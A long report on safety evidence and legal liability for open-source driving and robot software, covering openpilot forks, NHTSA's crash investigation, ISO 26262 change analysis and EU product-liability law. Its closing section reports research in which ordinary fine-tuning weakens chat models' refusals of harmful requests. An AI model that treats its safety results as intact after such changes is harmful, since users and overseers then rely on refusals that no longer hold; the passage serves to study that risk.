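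If a car keeps its factory emergency braking, that system can still brake when openpilot does not. The 0.9.9 release notes confirm that Teslas keep theirs. Owners of other models would need to check, because openpilot replaces the factory cruise control in many cars, and the *opendbc* readme listed openpilot's own emergency braking only as a longer-term goal.

US regulators have treated a system's failure to act as more than a quality problem. NHTSA examined how Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, detects stationary vehicles at highway speeds (The Verge, *The NHTSA is looking further into Ford's BlueCruise*). In September 2026, it began investigating openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

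comma.ai's statement about functional safety could be true of a car that drives straight into a parked lorry. Overlooking the lorry is a SOTIF failure, and the driver is the only protection against it. The panda's tests provide good evidence that a driver can take over, but none about how often drivers do so in time.

### Safety layers that can act

At level 4 nobody is ready to take over, so the driving system cannot simply shut off when it fails. A bus braking gently at 2 m/s² from 35 km/h needs almost five seconds and 24 m to stop, and something has to steer it until then.

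The Autoware Foundation's reference design includes a safety island, a second processor that stays in control when the main computer fails. Arm published a demonstration in which the main computer runs Autoware and the island computes the steering. The Autoware Foundation's version moves Autoware's trajectory follower, the code that keeps the vehicle on its planned path, to an Arm processor designed for safety uses. The two computers have separate message networks, and a bridge forwards only the messages the island needs.

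*Collaborative Blueprint for Safe and Secure Mixed-Critical Orchestration in Autonomous Vehicles*, a white paper by the Autoware Foundation and two industry groups, describes a proof of concept in which the island takes over when the system detects a fault in perception or planning. The island then carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, continuing to steer and brake until the vehicle reaches a safe state. The foundation reports that in tests, messages between the computers arrived within a fixed time.

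The island can do something the panda cannot, but it relies more on other components and needs more evidence. It takes the planned path and the vehicle's position from the main computer, so a wrong position will make it steer wrongly even though its own memory and timing are well protected. It also depends on the fault being detected. In JAIST's cut-in crash there was no fault to detect, so an island following Autoware's plan would have driven into the same car.

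The island's software is also harder to verify than a list of thresholds. Its steering controller predicts the vehicle's motion and solves an optimisation problem to choose each command. The foundation compiles this code from the ordinary Autoware packages, which come without the safety evidence that ISO 26262 requires. An Arm processor suited to safety work comes with evidence about the chip, but somebody would still have to qualify the steering software.

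The airport-vehicle notes describe a different design, in which a learned planner drives while an older, rule-based planner runs alongside it. A small program called an arbitrator chooses between their commands. In one example requirement, the arbitrator must switch to the older planner within 20 milliseconds if the learned planner has sent no valid command for 500 milliseconds. At 15 km/h the vehicle covers about 2.2 m in those 520 milliseconds. The older planner supplies a substitute for the missing command, but the team has to develop a second planner as well as the arbitrator to ASIL B.

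### Protective stops in robots that run ROS

Robot builders usually have an easier task, because a robot on a factory floor can simply stop. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, calls this a protective stop. ISO 13849 grades the controls that perform the stop from performance level a to e. Level d, a common requirement for these controls, allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. According to the airport notes, ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires level d for braking and for detecting people.

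An ordinary computer running ROS has no safety rating, so builders put the protective stop outside ROS. A safety-rated laser scanner monitors the area around the robot and connects directly to a safety controller, which stops the motors when someone steps into the area. ROS can use the scanner's measurements to plan a route, but it cannot cancel the stop, and the scanner and controller keep working if ROS crashes.

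This arrangement can act when the learned model fails to because it senses the surroundings independently and its response is nearly always safe. A car on a motorway has neither advantage, because no similarly simple sensor reliably detects a stopped car at 130 m and a sudden stop can cause a crash.

The protective stop still depends on the robot's speed. In one set of example requirements in the airport notes, the vehicle must detect an object 20 cm wide from at least 2 m away within 100 milliseconds, and may drive at 8 km/h near aircraft and 15 km/h on service roads. At 8 km/h it travels 0.22 m before detection is complete and can stop in the remaining 1.78 m by braking at 1.4 m/s². At 15 km/h it would need to brake at 5.5 m/s², which is probably too much for a loaded baggage vehicle. The builder therefore needs a longer detection range on service roads, and must also enforce the speed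 limits outside ROS. Otherwise a planning error could make the vehicle drive too fast to stop in time, even with a working scanner.

Stopping is not safe for every robot. If a safety controller cuts the power to a two-legged robot's legs, the robot falls over, possibly onto the person the controller was meant to protect. Its builders need a safety layer that can keep the robot balanced until it has sat down or reached a support, which is much harder to verify than a switch that cuts the power.

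## Changing certified software, and the openpilot forks

comma.ai's safety evidence for the panda, the processor that checks openpilot's commands, holds only while the panda's own rules stay the same, and anyone who downloads openpilot can change them. Carmakers change their software all the time too, but they have to work out which safety evidence survives each change.

### One number, changed by a carmaker

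Part 8 of ISO 26262 sets out the steps for making a change. Someone files a change request that gives the reason, the exact change and the version it applies to. Engineers then do a change impact analysis, in which they list the requirements, code, tests and documents affected, check whether the change touches another company's work, and consider what it could do to safety. Those with authority, such as the project manager and the safety manager, accept, reject or postpone the request. If they accept it, the team makes the change, repeats the affected checks and records which products received which version.

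Part 2 of the standard also requires an impact analysis when a company reuses an unmodified system in a new environment. Steering software that worked well in a small car, for example, needs one before it goes into a van.

Suppose a carmaker sells a lane-centring system that limits sideways acceleration to 2.5 m/s². Customers complain that it fails on tight bends, so an engineer proposes raising the limit to 3 m/s², which means changing one number in one file.

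The analysis starts by tracing the old limit to a requirement that the driver be able to correct a wrong steering command, and to a test in which drivers did so at 2.5 m/s². At the new limit, a fault moves the car a metre sideways in 0.82 seconds instead of 0.89. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car is 3.4 m off course by then instead of 2.8 m. The old test does not cover the new limit, so the team has to repeat it.

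If drivers cope just as well, the team reruns the limiter's own tests and updates the safety case. If they cope worse, the controllability class may rise from C2 to C3. On a motorway, with severity S3 and exposure E4, that raises the hazard from ASIL C to ASIL D, and all the software that implements the requirement then needs the stricter rating, including the parts nobody changed.

Type approval adds a second check. UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. It requires a carmaker to run a software update management system, which an authority audits and certifies for at most three years. Before each update, the carmaker must record which vehicles will get it, whether it suits their hardware, and whether it adds or alters functions. The carmaker must also record whether the update affects anything covered by type approval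 or any other system the car needs for safe driving.

In this example the update affects the type approval, because the carmaker declared its maximum sideways acceleration when it applied for approval of the steering. The carmaker has to go back to the authority before it sends the update. It must also tell owners what will change, and if the installation fails, the car must return to the old version or go into a safe state. Carmakers can store an identification number for the approved software in the car, where an inspector can read it through the diagnostic port. This update would change that number. An update that only corrected a spelling mistake in a menu would need an entry in the carmaker's records but no new approval.

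Regulation 156 applies to vehicle manufacturers, and the United States has not joined the UN agreement behind it. comma.ai sells an add-on device, mostly for cars in the United States, so nobody has to approve its updates.

### How openpilot became open source

In 2016, comma.ai announced the comma one, a $999 driver-assistance device that owners would fit to their own cars. In October, before the company had delivered any, NHTSA sent it a special order, a legal demand for information. The agency asked how people would install the device, how it worked and what made it safe, according to Auto Business Review (2026), a Chinese trade magazine. The company dropped the product on October 28, as Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016) reported. About a month later it published openpilot's code and an early hardware design so people could build the device themselves.

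The special order kept an unproven product off the market, but the software still reached the road, with more people able to alter it and no single seller for NHTSA to question. comma.ai later went back to selling hardware. Its current device, the comma four, also costs $999, and the company says it takes about 15 minutes to install. Buyers can load either openpilot or a fork of it.

### What comma.ai can enforce against a fork

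comma.ai's *Safety* page sets four conditions for forks. The company can back them up only in limited ways.

| Rule | What backs it up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Do not disable or weaken driver monitoring | A ban from comma.ai's servers | The car can still steer without the servers |
| Do not disable or weaken the checks for excessive steering or braking | The same ban | The same gap |
| If you change the safety code, do not use the openpilot name | Trademark law | Forks that already have their own name |
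| If you change the safety code, keep the full set of safety tests and pass them | Anyone can run the tests on published code, and comma.ai can ban the fork | Private changes, and anything the tests do not cover |

These rules are not part of openpilot's MIT licence, so ignoring them does not breach it. The ban applies to a fork's users as well as its developers, so users who want comma.ai's online services have a reason to avoid forks that break the rules.

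A fork's author may want to make the same change as the carmaker and raise the limit on sideways acceleration. The change would fail comma.ai's tests, which check the old limit. The author could then either give up the change or break the fourth rule by rewriting the tests. For anyone who obeys them, the rules are stricter on this point than ISO 26262, which lets a carmaker raise the limit if it produces new evidence.

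An author can swap in a different neural network, or make the car follow the one ahead more closely, and still pass every safety test, because the tests cover only the panda's rules. Nobody has to record the reason for such a change, analyse its effects or explain it to users.

The ban may also leave comma.ai with less data on the cars it has most reason to worry about, because devices running openpilot upload some driving data by default and a banned car presumably cannot.

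### Five crashes and one investigation

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26007, of openpilot and the comma three, comma 3X and comma four, covering about 30,000 devices. In five crashes, cars with these devices hit slow or stopped vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. Lambert reports that the agency learned of the crashes from a consumer complaint, police, and the reports that companies must file under its Standing General Order on crashes involving driver assistance and automated driving.

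A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA can close it or move to a fuller engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* quotes the agency as saying it will assess the system's performance and the "safeguards that are intended to ensure safe operation".

The table describes three of the crashes, with details from Auto Business Review and from IT Home (2026), a Chinese news site that relayed a TechCrunch report and the Louisiana police account.

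| Crash | What the reports describe | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri, September 2025 | A 2020 Honda Accord hit a vehicle ahead at about 82 mph, causing serious injuries | Whether driver monitoring was on, and what it did |
| Louisiana, February 2026 | A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty, marked police car stopped in the left lane with its lights on; two rear-seat passengers died | What the software on the device had changed |
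| Utah, July 2026 | A 2021 Toyota Corolla hit a stopped car at about 56 mph | Whether openpilot was controlling the speed |

Lambert found four of the five crash reports in NHTSA's public data, and only the Louisiana one involved a death. The missing fifth report therefore probably concerns the other fatal crash, which killed one person.

NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", which may not mean all five, and a device can be on without steering the car. The agency is also tentative about the cause, saying that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead.

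The role of forks is less certain still. comma.ai reported that the device in the Louisiana crash appears to have been running third-party software, which IT Home identifies as FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot. NHTSA says that some of the other cars may also have run modified versions. *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, adds that the forks bypassed some of the official safety limits. The other reports do not support this, and nobody has shown that FrogPilot's changes contributed to the crash. If FrogPilot used the same network and braking code as the official version, the official version might have hit the police car as well.

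In Missouri, the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep, according to Honda, which cited a police report and court papers. The car was doing about 82 mph when it hit the vehicle ahead, so it had not slowed down. The panda's limit on braking cannot explain that. Some part of the system failed to command braking, and it may not have been openpilot, which in some cars only steers while the factory cruise control handles speed. Driver monitoring should have detected that the driver was asleep. Investigators need the device's logs to find out whether it did, what warnings the device gave, and whether the device could have slowed the car.

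comma.ai had not answered TechCrunch's request for comment when IT Home relayed the report on September 27. NHTSA opened ten further investigations between October 23 and November 19, none of which concerned comma.ai, so the agency did not upgrade the case in those weeks.

Public figures do not show how often openpilot crashes. comma.ai's website advertises more than 400 million miles of use. Three deaths over that distance would be 0.75 per 100 million miles, below the 1.09 for all US driving in the mid-2010s. But NHTSA's five cases include only the crashes of one type that it knows about. People also use driver assistance heavily on motorways, which are safer than other roads, and attentive drivers have prevented an unknown number of crashes by braking themselves.

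### Ford's closed system hit stopped cars too

Ford's BlueCruise is closed software that owners cannot fork, but cars using it have crashed in the same way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, examined two cases in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In each case, a Mustang Mach-E was driving at night with BlueCruise engaged.

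In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford driver had been looking at the car's central screen. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone and killed the drivers of both. The Ford driver was impaired and had probably been using a phone. In both cases a car ahead had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier, which is the cut-out manoeuvre that the JAIST researchers tested on Autoware. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered away before impact.

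The NTSB judged that both situations were probably beyond the cars' collision-avoidance systems. It also found weaknesses in the driver monitoring. A brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without a warning. The system could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

Tesla's Autopilot has the same problem. When NHTSA began investigating it in 2021, the agency had identified 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes despite flashing lights, flares or cones (Fortune, 2021). The Louisiana crash closely resembles these.

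The difficulty is partly technical, because cruise control systems have to ignore many stationary things, such as signs and bridges, to avoid braking constantly. NHTSA's initial review found that BlueCruise could falsely detect stationary objects at longer distances, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature*. A maker can reduce false alarms by discounting distant stationary objects, but then the car reacts late to a real obstacle, and at 75 mph it covers 100 m in three seconds.

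Open source is therefore a poor explanation for the basic failure, but it may make the consequences worse. BlueCruise works only on mapped highways, according to WardsAuto, while 快科技 reports that drivers can use openpilot on any road at up to 90 mph. comma.ai chose to allow this, and a company with closed software could have done the same. But if comma.ai limited openpilot to certain roads, a fork could remove the limit. A Ford owner cannot remove BlueCruise's limits or weaken its driver monitoring, although the NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking.

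### Who could have known, warned or recalled

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when NTSB investigators contacted the company, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. The data its cars sent back did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. A closed system therefore does not guarantee that its maker knows what is happening on the road. But Ford did know which software its cars were running, whereas after the Louisiana crash comma.ai could say only what the device appeared to be running.

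comma.ai already knew about the weakness in general. Its documentation warns that vehicles stopped in the same lane can affect openpilot's cruise control. The people who died in Louisiana were sitting in the back seat, and neither they nor the police officers at the scene had any reason to have read it. A warning like this can reach the person who installs the device and hardly anyone else whom the device puts at risk.

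The maintainer of a fork inherits the weakness along with the code. They can send a new version to everyone who has installed the fork, but may be an unpaid volunteer who sees few crash reports, and comma.ai's rules for forks do not require them to look for more. Toyota and Honda made the cars but did not choose the software, and have no agreement with whoever wrote it.

NHTSA has the most power to act. In guidance published in 2016, the agency said it regards software, including software added after a car is sold, as motor vehicle equipment. comma.ai also sells a physical device, so NHTSA can treat it as an equipment manufacturer and press it to recall the device. It is less clear whether the agency could do the same to a volunteer who gives a fork away. Courts decide separately who pays the victims.

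Recalling software is hard even for a company that controls every copy. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to improve Autopilot's safeguards and sent the fix over the air. One part of the fix, a sharper slowdown to alert drivers when Autopilot switches off, worked only if the driver turned it on. Fortune (2024) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, doubted that much analysis went into the fix. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, updated its whole fleet by November 17, 2025 to stop its cars passing school buses that were letting children on or off. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified by November 2026 happened after the update, and the agency is investigating whether the fix was adequate.

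comma.ai would have the same trouble designing a good fix, and then the extra problem of getting it to forked devices. It can correct openpilot, but a car running a fork gets the correction only when the fork's maintainer copies it across. Auto Business Review suggests that the company may have to control software versions more tightly and restrict forks that nobody has verified. If comma.ai locked its devices to software it had approved, it could update all of them and would know what each one was running. It would also stop people from improving openpilot for their own cars, which is how a company with a few dozen employees came to support more than 300 models.

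Locking the devices would not reach everyone either. Some people run openpilot on a phone, according to 快科技, and comma.ai has no list of them. Devices that already take their updates from a fork would not get the lock automatically. If the fork's maintainer has lost interest, those drivers will keep the old code until they replace it themselves.

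## Who pays when open-source code causes harm

NHTSA cannot order compensation for crash victims. Victims have to claim from the driver, usually through the driver's insurer, and sometimes from the companies behind the car, the device or the software. Open-source developers use their licences to try to avoid such claims.

### What a licence can exclude

The licences of Autoware and openpilot both disclaim liability. openpilot's readme has also carried a notice that the software is "not a product" and a clause requiring users to indemnify comma.ai, which means covering the company's losses if somebody sues over their use of the software.

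A person who downloads the code accepts these terms in return for permission to use it. If the code wrecks their robot, the developer can rely on the disclaimer. A pedestrian whom the robot hits has not accepted the terms, and two people cannot sign away a third person's rights, so a court would decide the pedestrian's claim as if the disclaimer did not exist. The indemnity does not affect that claim either. At most it lets comma.ai recover the damages from the user afterwards, if a court enforces the indemnity and the user can pay.

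The disclaimer can even count against a company that builds the code into a product. Its engineers received written notice that nobody vouched for the code, so the company will struggle to argue that it was careful if it shipped the code untested.

The license's disclaimer also gives limited protection against claims by the person who accepted it. American courts generally do not let a commercial seller of a new product use a disclaimer to defeat a claim for bodily injury. The disclaimer works best against claims for lost money, such as the cost of a start-up's wasted engineering time.

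Autoware's Apache licence allows a company that passes the code on to offer a warranty, but only in its own name and only if it protects the other contributors from any resulting claims. A company that sells Autoware with a warranty therefore takes on the other contributors' risk from that warranty as well as its own.

### Carelessness and defects

A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury as a result. Under strict product liability, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but it does not matter whether the maker was careful.

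Suppose a programmer's mistake makes a robot arm swing too far and break a worker's wrist. In a negligence case, the two sides would argue about code reviews and tests, and Apex.AI's 2,000 pages of certification documents would be a strong defence. In a strict-liability case, those documents would help only so far as they showed that the arm was safe.

The difference is smaller in American disputes about design. Many states ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the injury, which makes the maker's choices relevant again. After a crash involving a driver-assistance device, for instance, a claimant could argue that the device should have slowed the car when the driver stopped watching the road.

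In the United States, strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. A volunteer who publishes code is not such a business, so a claimant would have to prove negligence, including that the volunteer owed strangers a duty of care. There seems to be no reported case in which a claimant has succeeded in this over a physical injury.

### The component-supplier rule

American law gives companies that supply parts some protection. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of product-liability law that many courts follow, makes the supplier of a component liable for harm from the finished product only if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product's design and the integration made the product defective.

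In the earlier example of the missing message, the component was sound and the carmaker had left out the timer, so the component's supplier would generally not be liable. If the supplier's engineers had helped design the braking program and agreed that it needed no timer, the supplier could be liable too.

An open-source maintainer who answers a stranger's question on a forum plays little part in designing that stranger's product, but a company that sells integration support for the same software plays a much larger part and should charge enough to cover the added liability risk.

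A supplier may also have to warn about dangers in the finished product. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered ship equipment that needed asbestos parts from other companies. It held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part that makes the combination dangerous, the manufacturer knows or should know this, and it has no reason to expect users to recognise the danger. The ruling covers only maritime cases, but a lawyer suing the publisher of a driving network could argue that the same reasoning applies.

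The component-supplier rule helps least when the parties disagree about whether the component was sound. A message component either delivered the message or did not. But a neural network that misses one stopped lorry in ten thousand may be defective or may be as good as anyone could expect, and the rule gives no way to decide which.

### The European Union's new law

Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's first product-liability directive, from 1985, covered software. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or runs in the cloud. It treats software developers as manufacturers, who are strictly liable for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data.

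Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The recitals, which are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, say that contributing code or posting it in a public repository does not count as putting it on the market, unless someone does so as part of a business. They also place non-profit organisations outside the law in principle. The exclusion ends when the supplier charges a price, or takes personal data in exchange and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

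The price does not have to be for the software itself. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article for small Austrian businesses, Januschewsky (2026) doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the exclusion, because the business setting probably matters more than the tool being free.

When a manufacturer builds excluded software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for defects in that software and the volunteers who wrote it are not. A company selling Autoware-based buses in Europe would therefore be liable for defects in Autoware. If a contributor runs a business, the victim can claim the full amount from either the contributor or the product's manufacturer, and the two then settle the shares between themselves. A small software company can agree in advance that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from it, but the victim can still claim from either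 company.

Contract terms cannot limit or exclude liability towards an injured person, even a user who accepted the licence. This goes further than the ordinary rule that a contract does not bind people who never agreed to it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A warning does not make an unsafe product acceptable, and the maker must allow for foreseeable misuse, including a user's lapse in concentration. This weakens comma.ai's argument that the driver is responsible for braking. A European court could accept that openpilot is a level 2 system and still hold that people predictably lose concentration when using such systems.

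The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose its evidence, such as the device's logs. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if they are excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons and the claimant shows that they are likely. The recitals list machine learning among the reasons for such difficulty. The company can rebut either presumption.

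### When the law applies, and where

The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. The original text covered only products from after December 9, and the old law applied only before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold on December 9. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

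Devices that people already own remain under the old law, but a software update large enough to be a substantial modification can change that. The recitals treat the updated product as new from the day of the update, so a driving device from 2024 could come under the new law if it were substantially updated in 2027.

The 27 member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8 and the official gazette published it on October 27. Austria had only a ministry's draft on December 4. At least four states have therefore finished,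 and perhaps a few more, since Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to finish in the autumn.

In a member state that has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, which may or may not be enough to cover software.

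The states may also differ on the development-risk defence, which applies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. According to Reed Smith, Finland will still exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. After a crash, a company could use the defence by arguing that nobody could have found the flaw in its neural network. That argument might be harder to make if the company had published the network, since any outsider could have run the test that exposed the flaw.

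### Who becomes the manufacturer after a change

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. If product-safety rules set a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of a hazard or increases the risk.

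The new manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the damage came from a part the modification did not affect. For example, a company that sells a fork with a new steering controller could avoid liability for damage caused by braking code it did not change.

These rules mostly don't apply to private owners, because a person who changes a product for their own use isn't supplying it commercially. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation likewise excludes changes that consumers make for themselves.

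The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from January 20, 2027, sets a separate threshold for robots. A physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. Non-professionals who alter a machine for their own use are exempt.

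For example, a warehouse robot that brakes at 1 m/s² and has a safety scanner with a range of 1.5 m can stop from 1 m/s in half a metre. If an integrator changes the software so that the robot travels at 2 m/s, it needs 2 m to stop, which is more than the scanner's range. The integrator then has to fit a longer-range scanner and reprogram the safety controller, so the change is substantial.

Suppose the integrator keeps the old speed but installs a learned planner that weaves unpredictably between workers. The risk of a collision goes up, but if the existing protective stop is still adequate, the robot may need no new protection. The change would then not be substantial under the Machinery Regulation. The liability rules use the same threshold, so the integrator might avoid becoming the manufacturer of the whole robot. It could still be liable as the maker of the planner if it supplied the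 planner commercially. I think the Machinery Regulation's definition is weak here because it depends on hardware and control measures, while the danger may come from the robot's behaviour.

The regulation's record-keeping rules suit software better. A machine must log each version of safety software that anyone uploads to it and keep that record for five years after the upload. A record like that could have helped comma.ai after the Louisiana crash.

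### Automated vehicles in Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan and the UK both make sure that someone pays the victim before anybody argues about the software.

Under Japan's Automobile Liability Security Act, whoever operates a vehicle for their own benefit, usually its owner or a transport company, must compensate anyone the vehicle injures. The operator avoids liability only by proving that it and the driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. In 2018 a transport ministry panel recommended keeping this rule for vehicles up to level 4 automation.

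On the Shiojiri bus route, the operator is probably the city's promotion corporation. Its insurer would pay an injured pedestrian and could then claim from TIER IV if the software caused the injury. Japan's product-liability law covers only tangible goods, so a defect in the software would count as a defect in the vehicle or device that contains it. A programmer who only published part of the code would not have made a product under that law.

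In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can recover the money from whoever was responsible. An insurer may refuse to compensate an insured person for their own injuries if the accident resulted from software changes that the policy prohibited and that the person made or knew about. Other injured people still receive compensation, and the insurer can reclaim it from the person who altered the software if the policy allows this.

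The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorised self-driving entity, a company that must answer to the government for how the vehicle drives. The company must show good repute, sound finances and the ability to keep the vehicle safe, including after updates. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself. The government has planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

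An open-source project without a company behind it could hardly become such an entity. Neither Act's special rules would help someone hit by a car running openpilot, because openpilot is only a level 2 system. The ordinary law on careless drivers and the driver's compulsory insurance would apply instead.

### One crash and four parties

Suppose a non-profit foundation maintains an open-source driving project. A volunteer contributes a filter that makes the software ignore distant stationary objects, so that cars no longer brake for bridges, and the foundation includes it in a release. A company sells a device that runs this release. In March 2027 an owner in Germany buys one and replaces the software with a fork, whose author kept the filter but removed the check that the driver is watching the road. The owner is reading a message on the motorway when the car hits a stationary van and injures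 the van's driver.

| Party | Under the new EU rules | In a typical US state |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Exempt, since contributing code is not commercial supply | Negligence only, if the volunteer owed the van driver a duty of care |
| Foundation | Exempt, unless it supplies the release commercially | Negligence, with a somewhat better case because it reviewed the filter |
| Company | Liable for the filter as if it had written it, but will dispute responsibility for the missing check | Claims for defective design and failure to warn, with the fork as a defence |
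| Owner | Not a manufacturer, but liable under German traffic law | Negligence for not watching the road |

The van driver would probably claim first from the owner's insurer. German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable even when not at fault, and the compulsory insurer has to pay the victim directly. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the company, since the new EU rules let whoever takes over the victim's rights bring the claim.

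If the filter caused the crash, the insurer has a good case, because the company's own release would have missed the van too. The company could object that the copy that failed came from the fork's author, but the defect was already there when the company sold the device. The owner was reading a message, but that would not reduce what the company owes, because a third party's fault does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. The owner's fault could reduce compensation for the owner's own injuries.

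The case is harder if an attentive driver would have braked in time, because then the missing check matters. A manufacturer is not liable for a defect that arose after the sale through a change outside its control. A change is within its control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it, but making the change technically possible, or failing to forbid it, is not consent. This protects the carmaker, which only built a car that the device could connect to.

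The device company's liability depends on how it treats forks. In an example from the recitals, a television maker is liable for a video app that it advertises but that the buyer has to download from someone else. A company that advertises its device as running a particular fork would be in much the same position. A company that publishes conditions for forks, as comma.ai does, may have consented to forks that meet them. Since comma.ai's conditions forbid weakening driver monitoring, the company could argue that it never consented to this fork.

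The remaining party who could be liable is the fork's author. An author who sells subscriptions may have become the manufacturer of the modified device, which would make them liable for the missing check but probably not for the filter. A hobbyist who gives the fork away is exempt. In that case, if the missing check caused the crash and the company did not consent to its removal, no manufacturer is liable. The owner's insurer bears the cost, and an owner who was hurt would have no product-liability claim against anyone.

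American courts have dealt with a similar problem in older machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer was not liable for defective design when a customer had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a young worker lost part of an arm in a meat grinder whose guard someone had removed. The same court held that the manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about a modification it could foresee. A company whose devices can load modified versions of its software can foresee that people will install them, so its warning would need to reach those people.

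The owner's inattention would not necessarily protect the company in the United States either. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver, using Autopilot, had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, most of it in punitive damages, and Tesla contested the verdict. The case involved closed software from a single maker, so it does not settle how to divide blame between a company and the developers of a fork.

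### What courts have yet to decide

No court has applied the new EU rules, which take effect on December 9. One early dispute may concern the recordings that openpilot devices upload, which comma.ai uses to train its networks. If the recordings are personal data and users supply them in exchange for the software, openpilot loses its open-source exclusion, even if the user paid nothing. The company could reply that users can turn the uploads off.

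Courts will also have to decide what the recitals mean by excluding "the mere source code of software" from products. The exclusion makes sense for a listing printed in a book, but much of openpilot is written in Python, and a computer runs Python programs from their source code. A developer who publishes such a program commercially should not expect to escape liability by arguing that it is mere source code.

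In the United States, courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. The question matters much more for downloaded software than for software inside a device, because the device is clearly a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties later agreed to settle.

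Settlements like this one leave the law unclear for everybody else. European rulings may be easier to find, because the new rules require member states to publish final appeal judgments and the European Commission to collect them in a public database.

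## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety evidence

In a lawsuit over a fine-tuned model, both sides would want to know which of the developer's safety tests still applied, because the developer tested only the model it released and someone else has since changed the weights.

When carmakers change software, they use a change impact analysis to work out which safety evidence still holds. Suppose a hotel chain downloads an open-weight chat model and fine-tunes it on 1,600 past replies to guests, none of which mentions crime. The developer's tests showed that the original model almost always refused to help with crimes, but experiments show that such results often don't hold after fine-tuning, even on unrelated examples. An engineer used to working with code might miss this, list "replies to guests" as the affected function, and keep the developer's other results.

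### Ordinary data can weaken refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary datasets of general instructions, programming tasks, school maths problems and medical questions. They made 138 versions, each trained for 200 steps. Most used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests and used another language model to judge whether it complied. In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

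Before fine-tuning, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. LoRA training on general instructions or programming tasks raised that to between 34% and 59%, and training all the model's weights raised it to between 54% and 84%. After training on maths or medical questions, the rate stayed below 2%.
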